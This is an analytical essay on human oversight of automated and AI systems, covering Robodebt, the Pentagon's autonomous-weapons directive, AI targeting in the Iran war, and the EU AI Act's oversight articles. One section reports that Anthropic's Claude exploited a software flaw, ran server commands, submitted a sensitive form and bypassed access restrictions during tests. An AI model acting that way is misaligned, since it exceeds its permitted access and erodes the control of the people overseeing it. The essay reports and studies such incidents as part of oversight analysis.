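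Ministers could have paused the scheme in any week of those four years, and better information alone would not have been enough to make them do so. Pausing was probably less attractive because the budget counted on the money the scheme was meant to recover, which the government would have had to find elsewhere. The Royal Commission recommended considering a body to monitor and audit automated decisions, but as the recommendation is worded, that body could not halt a scheme. It could make ignoring the evidence more embarrassing, but the decision to stop would remain with ministers, who had failed to stop this scheme.

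### Stopping without a court order

Other organisations have restricted AI before a court forced them to. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes how its AI model, Claude, behaved on real websites during tests and everyday internal work. Claude submitted a sensitive form when it should not have, exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, and worked around restrictions, including one on data that required a token or a fee. US government agencies ran some of the websites, and Anthropic notified them. It judged that the cases it had found caused minimal harm. Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, reports that the company cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

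A researcher running one of those tests might have seen a single odd form submission and corrected it. By comparing cases across many tests, the company could see that Claude was repeatedly getting around limits, and it could remove internet access from all the evaluations at once. The people who saw the pattern could also act on it, which was not the case in Australia.

It was a fairly easy case, however, because Anthropic made the model, designed the tests and controlled the connection, so it needed nobody's permission, and no customer lost a service. The suspension also applied to evaluations, although some of the incidents had happened in ordinary internal use. The public account of how serious the incidents were comes from Anthropic itself.

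Anthropic had used the same power a few weeks before, with more disruption to its work. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) describes how the company moved teams to other work and let each return only after it had met security criteria. Deciding in advance what would end a suspension is valuable because people otherwise tend to lift it when they become impatient. Axios also noted that neither Anthropic nor its rival OpenAI was stopping development altogether.

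New York City and Los Angeles, the two largest school districts in the United States, restricted students' use of generative AI in September 2026. New York banned it in elementary and middle schools, while Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all students, according to Education Week's *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?* (2026). New York's ban mainly limits who may use the technology, and the Los Angeles moratorium suspends its use. A teacher can reject an essay written by a chatbot, but cannot easily tell from one essay whether a whole year group is learning less.

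A school district can announce a ban on AI more easily than it can enforce one. It can block a chatbot on its own computers, but it has little control over phones at home, and suppliers are building AI into products that schools already use. If the district cannot switch off those features separately, it must either accept them or give up the whole product, so its authority over AI depends partly on contracts it signed for other purposes.

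### Making the term specific enough to use

Anderson and Fort criticize the term "human in command" as too general. If it covers every problem that might arise with an AI system, they argue, an engineer can hardly follow an instruction to design a system according to it. Even the simplest part of it, the ability to shut the system down, cannot solve every problem when a factory has built AI deeply into a production line, and believing that it can gives a false sense of security.

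The way people use the term supports the complaint. Besides the loan officer, Kandikatla and Radeljić's examples of human-in-command include a clinical-trial researcher who approves, modifies or rejects an AI's predictions of safety risks, which is again only an approval step.

Dividing the authority into five powers answers much of this, because an organisation can assign each power to a named person and test whether that person has it in practice. The tests below are for the bank.

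| Power | Holder | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Authorise | Risk committee | Look for proposals that the committee has refused or changed |
| Set purpose and limits | Head of fraud | Send the software a payment that it should leave alone |
| See overall effects | Head of compliance | Pick a problem that call-centre staff know about and find out when the executives heard of it |
| Suspend | Duty manager | Switch the software off at a quiet hour and run the fallback |
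| Withdraw | Board | Price the move to another system and check that the contract allows it |

Each test can produce an unwelcome result, so it is more useful than asking managers whether they feel in control. The EU's expert group took a gentler approach in July 2020, when it turned its guidelines into ALTAI, a checklist that developers and deployers use to assess themselves, according to the European Commission. An organisation can use a checklist to notice a power it has neglected, but it also judges its own answers.

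The production line is a harder objection, which the five powers only partly answer. Testing the power to suspend would show the manufacturer that the line cannot run without the AI. It could then keep a slower manual process, divide the line so that one section can stop alone, or accept that it has given up this power and demand more evidence before authorising anything similar. Shutting off the AI would still not be a good response to every fault, but the manufacturer would at least know its options before an emergency.

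Another weakness of tests like the one for suspension is that they establish that a power exists, but not whether its holder will use it. The ministers responsible for Robodebt would have passed that test because they could have paused the scheme whenever they liked. An organisation can reduce the risk that such a power goes unused by committing in advance to conditions that trigger a review or a pause, such as a tribunal ruling that the method is unlawful, and by giving someone who did not approve the system a say in whether those conditions have been met.

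Human-in-command also places the burden of oversight more suitably, on the institution rather than the individual reviewer. Kandikatla and Radeljić cite Green's 2022 argument that people cannot perform the oversight that policies expect of them, and that policies relying on it lend legitimacy to faulty government algorithms. Green wanted institutions to become the main source of oversight instead. If an official had reviewed every Robodebt notice, the department could have cited that review as a safeguard while leaving the unlawful method unchanged.

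### The argument over giving up command

In November 2026, leaders of AI companies argued publicly about whether people should ever hand decision-making to superintelligent AI, meaning systems far more capable than humans. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, had raised the subject in a lecture at Harvard the month before. He said the industry shared a "silent consensus" that AI would take increasing control of companies and governing bodies. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) quotes him as saying that people agree on this because they think it is inevitable, not because they think it is good. Ball urged the audience to reject the consensus. His essay *The Silent Consensus* (2026), adapted from the lecture, appeared on OpenAI's website on 18 November as his personal view.

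A week later the dispute turned to Anthropic. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Proponents argue that if AI can cure diseases or prevent disasters better than anyone, refusing to hand over control becomes irrational and perhaps unethical. They compare handing over control to giving up driving once self-driving cars are demonstrably safer.

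Mills linked this view to past remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In February, Amodei said of life-critical cases that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. He also said that in many cases people would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that Amodei had often advocated human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

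Rival executives had been arguing the other side without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he wanted people to have agency over the future and called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). Elon Musk was less hopeful and repeated his long-held view that humans will become "like pet Labradors" once superintelligence arrives.

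Amodei replied on the day the Axios report appeared, calling it absurd to suggest that he wanted to surrender human free will. Axios stood by its report. Amodei said that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes and that society should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or ...". He opposes letting AI govern, but thinks that letting it complete a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, is often desirable and will save lives. He said it might still make sense to slow or stop some uses, for example to limit job losses or to prevent AI from developing more powerful AI with too little supervision.

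Amodei also accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products" (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman agreed with him, according to *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026).

Amodei's distinction resembles the one between being in or on the loop and being in command. Even if nobody watches self-driving cars, people are in command of them as long as a government can set their conditions of use and take them off the road. Amodei, Altman and Wang all say they want people to keep that kind of authority.

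People still disagree about whether humans can delegate more and more tasks and stay in command. Critics of the view that Mills described see a slippery slope, and they have a good argument, given how the five powers can become empty. A hospital that lets AI make every diagnosis may keep the legal right to withdraw it long after the last doctor who could manage without it has retired. The hospital would then have lost command without anyone deciding to give it up. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro quotes, fears something similar on a larger scale, with people no longer understanding finance, politics or science. The critics' argument applies to every company that sells increasingly autonomous AI, including those whose leaders speak most firmly about human control.

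OpenAI followed on 30 November with *People must remain in control of the future*, a proposal by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. It says that people should limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to them. The limits would change over time, and developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. Altman and Brockman want AI laboratories to agree on such limits, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

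In the commentary *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That may be too harsh, since a requirement to show safeguards before each step could delay or block a step. Like the bank's risk committee, it would give someone the chance to refuse. But a limit that can keep rising restrains developers only if someone else decides when to raise it. If the developers decide, the arrangement is like a bank letting its fraud team approve its own software.

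## The three forms in weapons and targeting

The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), replaced a 2012 policy of the same name. Under the directive, an armed service normally needs permission from three senior Pentagon officials to develop an autonomous weapon, and needs permission again before giving it to troops. The directive contains all three forms of oversight, though it does not use the terms "in the loop", "on the loop" or "in command".

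It covers weapons but not software that only suggests what to attack. That omission matters more now than in 2012, because the United States used such software on a large scale in its 2026 war on Iran.

### Who selects the target

The directive classifies a weapon by who selects its targets once someone has activated it.

| Weapon | If the operator selects no target | Operator's role in each attack |
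|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | It does not attack | In the loop |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | It selects a target and attacks unless the operator stops it | On the loop |
| Other autonomous | It selects a target and attacks | Out of the loop |

The last column shows the result of applying the causal test to the directive's definitions. Even in the bottom row, a person is in the loop for activating the weapon, and a commander who confines it to one area for one hour has set limits in advance.

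An operator can select a group of targets, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, but a type of tank is too broad to count as a selected group. A missile fired at ten tanks that an operator has picked out on a road is therefore a semi-autonomous weapon, even if the missile determines which one it hits, whereas a drone sent to destroy any tank of a certain model in a valley is an autonomous weapon.

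Missiles that find their target after launch are harder to classify. The directive treats them as semi-autonomous if the crew's tactics and procedures maximise the probability that the seeker will find only targets the operator selected. If a crew fired the same missile into a crowded strait, it might home in on a ship nobody had chosen. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) points out that some weapons are semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy.

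A weapon can also change category when its crew changes a setting. The Lieber Institute's *Why Binding Limitations on Autonomous Weapons Will Remain Elusive* criticises the definitions as imprecise for this reason, citing C-RAM, a system that defends against rockets, artillery shells and mortar rounds. The directive addresses part of the problem by treating a weapon with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes as autonomous under its approval rules, however crews expect to use it.

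### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The directive's main standard is that weapons must be designed so that their users can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" to the use of force. This does not require a human in the loop. The directive also does not define "appropriate", a gap that Liang (2026) notes in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

Some of its other requirements show what the standard might involve. A weapon must complete its attacks within a period and an area that match what the commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must break off or get more input from the operator. Suppose a commander sends a drone to attack radar vehicles within a ten-kilometre square over the next half hour. The commander has to judge beforehand what else might be in that square and whether the drone could mistake it for a radar vehicle. If the drone finds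 no target in that time, it must stop or get a person's approval to continue.

How good that judgement can be depends on how much the area changes after launch. A stretch of open sea may look much the same half an hour later, but a bus can enter a town square within seconds. The directive requires realistic testing against an enemy who adapts, and controls that trained operators can readily understand, but it does not demand the lowest possible risk. In its definition of failure, the aim is to reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still carrying out the mission.

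### Permission to build, permission to field

The senior review is a form of human-in-command oversight. It takes place before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second most senior American officer, take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment joins them for the second.

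Before development, the officials check the design, the test plans and a preliminary legal review. Before fielding, they check that tests have shown operators can exercise appropriate judgement, that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour, and that somebody will monitor changes in how and where troops use it. Two reviews are useful because the officials can refuse before the department has spent most of the money, and again once they know how the weapon performs.

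A substantial change to the weapon's algorithms, missions, surroundings or targets requires a new review. A commander also needs specific approval to use an exempt weapon in a way the exemption does not cover. These rules protect against a system approved for one purpose gradually being used for another, as would happen if a bank used a fraud score to decide who may open an account.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review "in cases of urgent military need". Gubrud (2015) objected to a similar waiver in the 2012 version. The objection is strong because the department is most likely to find a need urgent in wartime, when a hurried weapon can do the most harm. But a waiver still needs the consent of the department's second-ranking civilian, so nobody lower down can skip the review on their own authority.

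One way to test whether a committee has real power to authorise is to look for proposals it has refused or changed. Outsiders cannot easily do this at the Pentagon because, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023), officials repeatedly declined to discuss which weapons had been through the process. There are military reasons to keep such a list secret, but the secrecy means the public cannot tell whether the reviews are strict or a formality.

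### Why fast defences are exempt

Several types of weapon need no senior review. The most important exemption covers operator-supervised weapons that defend a base or a crewed vehicle, ship or aircraft against attacks that are urgent or too numerous to handle one at a time. These weapons may select only *materiel* (equipment) as targets. A similar exemption covers weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels, and semi-autonomous weapons are also exempt.

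The directive gives no reasons for the defensive exemption, but one may be that an operator would not have time to approve every interception. Suppose 12 missiles approach a ship at 300 metres a second and its radar detects them 24 kilometres away. They will arrive in 80 seconds. If the ship has to launch its interceptors at least 20 seconds before impact, the crew has 60 seconds to decide. An operator who needs 10 seconds to approve each interception can approve six, and the other six missiles get through. If the weapon fires by default, it can engage all 12. At 900 metres a second, the crew would have less than seven seconds, not enough to approve even one.

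Restricting targets to equipment also lowers the moral stakes, since destroying an incoming rocket normally kills nobody. Using the weapon only to defend a nearby base or ship limits where it will fire, though the directive also allows networked defences in which the weapon is somewhere else. These weapons are exempt only from the senior review, and the department still has to test them, review their legality and record why they qualify.

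The speed that justifies the exemption also weakens the supervision the exemption depends on. By definition, the operator of a supervised weapon must be able to end an attack before it causes unacceptable damage, just as any person on the loop must be able to intervene before harm occurs. If the weapon fires five seconds after detecting a target and the operator needs ten seconds to judge it, the operator cannot prevent the attack on the first target but may still prevent one on the second. Like a driver with automatic emergency braking, the operator is out of the loop for a single fast event and on the loop for the system's behaviour over a longer period.

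When most of the traffic is friendly, a mistaken target is most likely to be a friendly aircraft. Suppose 10,000 friendly flights and 10 enemy missiles pass an air-defence battery during a campaign. The battery's software recognises every missile but mistakes one friendly flight in 1,000 for a missile. It will select 20 targets, half of them friendly aircraft. Limiting the weapon to materiel targets does not protect the crews, because the software has mistaken their aircraft for missiles.

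The operator cannot solve this by vetoing every doubtful target, since a wrong veto could let a missile hit the ship. More time would help, and so would evidence not used in the weapon's classification, such as a flight plan or a call from the pilot's controller. Without either, safety depends mostly on decisions people made earlier, including which routes friendly pilots must fly and when the crew may switch the weapon to automatic fire.

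Senator Ruben Gallego raised the risk of friendly fire in a June 2026 letter about plans to revise the directive. Gallego (2026) asked how the new version would protect American troops from autonomous weapons, semi-autonomous weapons and targeting recommendations. He also warned that an incident could end American access to foreign bases or airspace, which would give an adversary a reason to trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing one.

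### The argument over the directive

Human Rights Watch campaigns for a treaty that would require meaningful human control over the use of force and prohibit weapons that operate without it. The directive falls short of that standard because it permits a weapon to select and attack people if senior officials approve. It is also a department's own policy, so the department can rewrite it and it does not bind other countries.

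Gubrud objects that the 2012 text, like the present one, exempted semi-autonomous weapons from review, including those meant to kill people, and argues that this gave them a green light. A developer could build nearly everything an autonomous weapon needs, such as software that finds, identifies and prioritises targets, but leave the final selection to an operator so that the weapon still counts as semi-autonomous. Removing that last step might then take only a small software change. The change would trigger a review under the 2023 rules, but by then the department would already own the weapon and might be using it in a war.

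Gubrud nevertheless calls the directive's definition of autonomy "quite helpful" because it avoids philosophical arguments about whether a machine has free will. The definition depends on whether a person has to intervene after activation.

Defenders of the policy often start by clarifying that the directive neither bans nor authorises any type of weapon and only determines which ones need extra scrutiny, as a commentary in Lawfare explains. A former member of the Pentagon office that rewrote it recalls in War on the Rocks that many people in the department thought it prohibited autonomous weapons, while campaigners seemed to imagine a secret stockpile of killer robots. If officials wrongly thought autonomous weapons were banned, a clearer text might lead to more of them, but it would also put those weapons before the people with authority to refuse them.

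The same author makes a military case for autonomy. In Ukraine, electronic warfare can cut the link between a drone and its pilot. A drone that needs approval for every attack then becomes useless, and so does a supervisor's stop button. A rule requiring a human in the loop would therefore give each side a reason to jam the other's drones, and would most harm the side that obeyed it.

This is a good argument against requiring an approval step for every weapon, but a weaker one for letting a weapon select people where civilians live, because losing the link also means nobody can correct a mistake. A government could accept autonomous attacks on warships or radar vehicles and still forbid disconnected drones from choosing human targets. The directive leaves that choice to the officials who review each weapon, whereas a treaty could settle it in advance for every state that joined.

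Less supervision during an attack also gives the weapon's designers more influence. Jovana Davidovic, a philosopher who studies military ethics, told Small Wars Journal that as a system becomes more autonomous, its developers' decisions increasingly determine what happens. Billings made a similar point about aircraft in 1991.

### When a machine draws up the list

Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir, identifies possible military targets and moves them into a queue for military leaders to consider. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, demonstrated it in a video that Palantir posted in March 2026. According to ABC 17 News, Stanley called it revolutionary and said people had previously done this work across eight or nine systems.

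A person who must approve each strike is in the loop for the strike, but not necessarily for compiling the list of possible targets. Software can select which of thousands of buildings an officer will consider and in what order, and the officer may never see the evidence against including a particular building. Retired Lieutenant General David Deptula told Task & Purpose that the critical distinction is between AI that supports the "kill chain", the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it, and AI that controls it. If an officer has too many targets and too little time, the AI's role could shift from support to control without any change in the rules.

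The directive covers only weapons, so it does not require senior review for software that only recommends targets. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the department should treat a software-driven kill chain as a weapon system in its own right. This would bring the target list under the kind of authority that already applies to the missile. The boundary is hard to draw because satellite imagery and ordinary databases also influence what gets bombed. A workable one might include software that nominates or ranks particular targets and exclude software that only stores what people have entered.

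Witnesses at a September 2026 congressional hearing warned that human approval might not be enough, because AI is taking a larger part in identifying targets and leaving people less time to intervene (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

An approval step for strikes has one advantage over the bank's, because an officer who wrongly rejects a valid target can often approve it the next day, but nobody can reverse a strike on the wrong building. Review can therefore be worthwhile even if it rejects more valid targets than invalid ones. But if 10 of 1,000 listed targets are wrong and the reviewers catch 60% of those, they will stop six wrong strikes and approve four.

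### The Iran war and the school in Minab

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, 2026) reports that Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. That averages one target every 86 seconds, but many officers can work at once, and planners may have prepared some of the targets long before. If each target took one officer half an hour to check, about 21 officers on duty around the clock could have checked 1,000 targets. The pace alone therefore does not prove that the review was superficial. An investigator would also need to know how many people reviewed targets, how long they spent on each and how many they rejected.

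One strike during the war hit a school in the Iranian city of Minab and killed about 120 children. By 26 November, the Pentagon had not released the findings of its inquiry.

The explanations so far come from the press. Newsweek describes reports that cite American officials and blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Maven was reportedly running Anthropic's model Claude at the time.

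Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, 2026, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in June that a human makes the final decision. He did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike (The Next Web, 2026, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used*).

These accounts do not necessarily conflict. Software can work as intended and still recommend a school as a target if its data describe the building as a military site. The person making the final decision may have no way to notice the mistake if their file contains the same old data. They need independent evidence, such as a recent image that someone has examined to verify the target.

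If the reports of ignored warnings are right, someone noticed a problem but could not stop the strike, or did not persuade the person who could. The tribunal members who rejected Robodebt's method were in a similar position. If the person approving the strike instead relied too much on AI, the approval step itself failed. Experiments with radiologists and other professionals have shown how easily such over-reliance happens. Only the Pentagon can establish which of these failures occurred, if its records are good enough.

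According to Tech Policy Press' *AI warfare is outpacing our ability to control it*, when people asked about reported AI-enabled strikes that killed civilians in Iraq in 2024, the department replied that it could not determine whether anyone had used AI. An organisation that cannot tell which decisions involved a system cannot measure how often the system is wrong, and so lacks one of the powers that command requires.

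### Rewriting the rules in Washington

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days (by 3 September) and to review it every year after that. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued the update, so the 2023 text may no longer be current.

The memorandum calls for faster adoption of AI and for systems that people can control. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and results and "take corrective action as needed". This definition describes human-on-the-loop oversight and does not require anyone to approve an action before the system takes it.

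The memorandum also addresses whether a supplier can share command with the government. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance inside the United States. In response, the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk and signed a contract with OpenAI instead (Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI*). The memorandum requires agencies to use contracts or other means to ensure that no company can block or disable an AI system on which troops depend. Elected governments have a better claim to command an army than software companies do, but this requirement removes an outside check while the department's internal ones are being revised.

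In the same month, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft of the annual defence bill that would turn the directive's review process into law. As Liang explains, the draft elaborates on "appropriate levels of human judgment" by requiring that autonomous weapons and military AI:

- allow people to supervise them and to intervene or end what they are doing;
- include fail-safe mechanisms for manual control;
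- give the people in control adequate monitoring data;
- keep records of the data and logic they used to select targets.

Taken literally, the supervision requirement would move weapons from the bottom row of the table to the middle one. It would be hard to apply to drones that must keep working when an enemy jams their links, unless supervision includes limits that someone sets before launch. The records requirement would make a strike like the one on Minab easier to investigate.

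The draft would also create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. It could include incidents like one Tech Policy Press describes, in which a rogue drone caused a tugboat to capsize during a US Navy test. The Pentagon's testing office would have to check that weapons work in realistic conditions, though the administration had proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

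The draft is firmer on nuclear weapons. It would prohibit using AI for any decision to launch or detonate one, but not for choosing their targets. For other weapons, it would ban AI from applying lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026). The scope of that ban depends on the meaning of "appropriate levels of human judgment", which the directive left undefined.

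The House committee's version left more to the Pentagon, but it covered software like Maven by requiring guidelines for AI that would "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about using force, including the choice of targets (Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*). Neither approach was especially partisan. The Republican majority on the Senate committee accepted text that came largely from Democrats, and the advocacy group ARI (2026) quotes Vice President JD Vance as saying that "decisions over life and death must be made by humans and not machines".

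The House Armed Services Committee released the final bill on 8 December, according to *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA* (Smith, 2026). The June drafts show what each committee wanted, but they are not a reliable guide to what the law will require. The final text, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), includes a section on standards for autonomous defences against small drones, a use that may well fall within the directive's exemption.

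The Pentagon is preparing to use more autonomous weapons. On 30 September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). It would be the military's twelfth combatant command. Two months later, an internal memo set a target of 1 October 2027 for it to begin operating (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). If the new command writes doctrine for autonomous weapons, it could greatly influence oversight, because doctrine helps determine which missiles count as semi-autonomous and therefore need no senior review.

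### Geneva and Shenzhen

International rules are further off. On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing rules for autonomous weapons. Experts have two years to draft a text. The governments did not decide whether it would be legally binding, as The Science Diplomat (2026) reports in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

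The presidents of the United States and China discussed AI in Shenzhen the same month. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails", but gave no details. In its account, China said that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control" (Thorbecke, 2026, *The AI arms race has a new front*). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, was more specific, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI.

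An officer who approves every strike would satisfy either formula. Arguably, so would an operator with five seconds to stop an interceptor, or an official who approved a weapon two years before it fired. To rule any of these out, the two governments would have to specify which decision a person must make and what must happen if that person does nothing. Neither has done so in public. *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (Voice of America, 2026) found no written statement from the talks that included the agreement Bessent described.

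## What European and British law asks of the overseer

European Union law already distinguishes between decisions made by people and those made by machines. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Refusing someone a loan is a typical example. The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, by contrast requires that people be able to oversee certain AI systems effectively, whether or not they take part in each decision.

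Under Article 22's exceptions, an organisation may leave a decision to software if this is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the result. The article does not apply if somebody is genuinely involved before the decision.

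### A credit score as a decision

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scores how likely people are to repay their debts and supplies the scores to lenders. A lender refused a loan to a person called OQ in the court papers after SCHUFA had supplied negative information. OQ asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held and erase what was wrong. SCHUFA disclosed the score and explained in general terms how it calculates scores, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also said that it made no decisions, because its customers decided whom to lend to.

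In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the EU ruled in case C-634/21 that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refused loans to consumers with too low a score in almost every case. A bank employee might have signed the refusal, but the score had already practically determined the outcome.

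The judges also saw a gap in protection if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision. OQ could then have demanded an explanation from the bank, which did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score, but not from SCHUFA itself.

Baum and Laux mention the ruling because their causal test, which asks whether an output can take effect without a person, does not settle what counts as a decision in law. Under that test, nobody was in the loop when SCHUFA calculated the score, though a bank employee may have been in the loop for the refusal. The ruling prevents a company from using human involvement in the refusal to excuse the lack of it in the scoring. It does not specify how often a lender must follow a score before it draws on it "strongly", so a lender that overrules one low score in five cannot be sure whether it does so.

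### Five abilities

Article 14 of the AI Act applies to high-risk systems, which include software that evaluates people's creditworthiness, as Leaseurope, a leasing industry federation, points out. The fraud software that blocks card payments is not high-risk, because the Act makes an exception for detecting financial fraud, so a lender's scoring software is a better example here.

The current text of the European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting. The provider can build them into the system or identify them for the deployer to carry out. Either way, the provider must supply the system in a form that lets overseers do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate".

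| Ability in paragraph 4 | What it might mean at a lender | Form it mainly serves |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies | Knowing that the model has seen few self-employed applicants, and noticing when it starts refusing most of them | On the loop |
| (b) Remain aware of automation bias | Remembering that it is easy to agree with a recommendation without reading the file | In the loop |
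| (c) Interpret the output correctly | Knowing whether a score of 70 is a probability of repayment or a rank among applicants | In or on the loop |
| (d) Decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Assessing an unusual applicant by hand, or granting a loan that the software refused | All three |
| (e) Intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state | Switching off automatic refusals and holding new applications for staff | On the loop |

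The third column is an interpretation, since none of the three terms appears in Article 14. The fourth ability is the hardest to place because it combines several powers. Someone in the loop can disregard a recommendation, while someone on the loop can override or reverse a decision the system has already taken. The EU expert group's 2019 definition of human-in-command included deciding not to use the system in a particular situation. But Article 14 gives this power to the person overseeing the case, who may have no say in whether the lender uses the software at all.

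The second ability, awareness of automation bias, is probably the weakest protection. Awareness does not stop people from showing the bias, and the physicians who had taken a 20-hour course in AI literacy still reasoned less accurately when their AI gave them bad advice. The Act does not require overseers to resist the bias, which would be much harder to check than awareness.

A safe state also has to be defined for software that moves nothing physical. If a lender's system treats every application it cannot score as a refusal, pressing "stop" would refuse every applicant. The button is useful only if the lender has already decided where applications go when the system stops.

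### Two people for a face match

Paragraph 5 adds a rule for remote biometric identification, which includes using cameras to pick a face out of a crowd. The deployer may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. This is the only rule in Article 14 that clearly requires an approval step, because the deployer may not act on the match if either person does nothing.

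Suppose a stadium uses such a system to look for people it has banned, and that each checker would spot 60% of the false matches. If they make their mistakes independently, only 16% of false matches will get past both. The pair will also reject more true matches than one checker would, about 4% if each wrongly rejects 2%. In practice, the two will make some of the same mistakes because they are looking at the same blurred picture. If the second checker also sees the first one's answer, the second may add very little, so the word "separately" is important.

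The rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. A false match in those settings can lead to an arrest or a deportation, so legislators can remove the second checker where a mistake would do the most harm.

Article 26 also limits how the police use AI to identify people from recorded material. They may not rely solely on the system's output to make a decision with an adverse legal effect. When they search for a particular suspect or convicted person, they must generally request authorisation before the search or within 48 hours, from a judicial authority or an administrative authority whose decisions are binding and open to court review. The authority is in the loop for the search if the police wait for its decision, but if they search first, it can only stop further use and have the linked data deleted.

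### What the deployer has to do

Article 14 requires providers to supply systems that people can oversee, while Article 26 makes deployers responsible for the oversight itself. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority", and to support them. A loan officer who needs a manager's signature to overturn a refusal arguably lacks that authority. The article does not limit caseloads, though an officer with a minute for each file will have little chance to use any training.

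Deployers must also monitor the system according to the provider's instructions. If they have reason to think that using it as instructed may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must tell the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay, and suspend its use. After a serious incident, they must inform the provider immediately, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. Banks and other financial institutions meet the monitoring duty by following the governance rules in financial services law.

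The suspension rule turns the power to suspend a system, one of the powers of human-in-command oversight, into a duty. The ministers behind Robodebt could have paused their scheme at any time but did not, which shows why a legal duty to act on warning signs is useful in addition to the power to do so. The duty still depends on a judgement that there is "reason to consider" the system a risk, and the deployer makes that judgement first.

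Two other duties make problems easier to find. Deployers must tell people when a high-risk system makes or helps to make decisions about them, since few would otherwise know to complain. They must also keep any system logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. An employer that deletes its logs after six months may never learn whether recruiters were right to overrule the software, because it can take a year to see how well a new employee does the job.

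### When the duties begin

Articles 14 and 26 do not apply yet. They were due to take effect for most high-risk systems on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force six days earlier and postponed them (White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). The new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in regulated products. The delay covers the first three sections of the Act's third chapter, which contain both articles (Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*).

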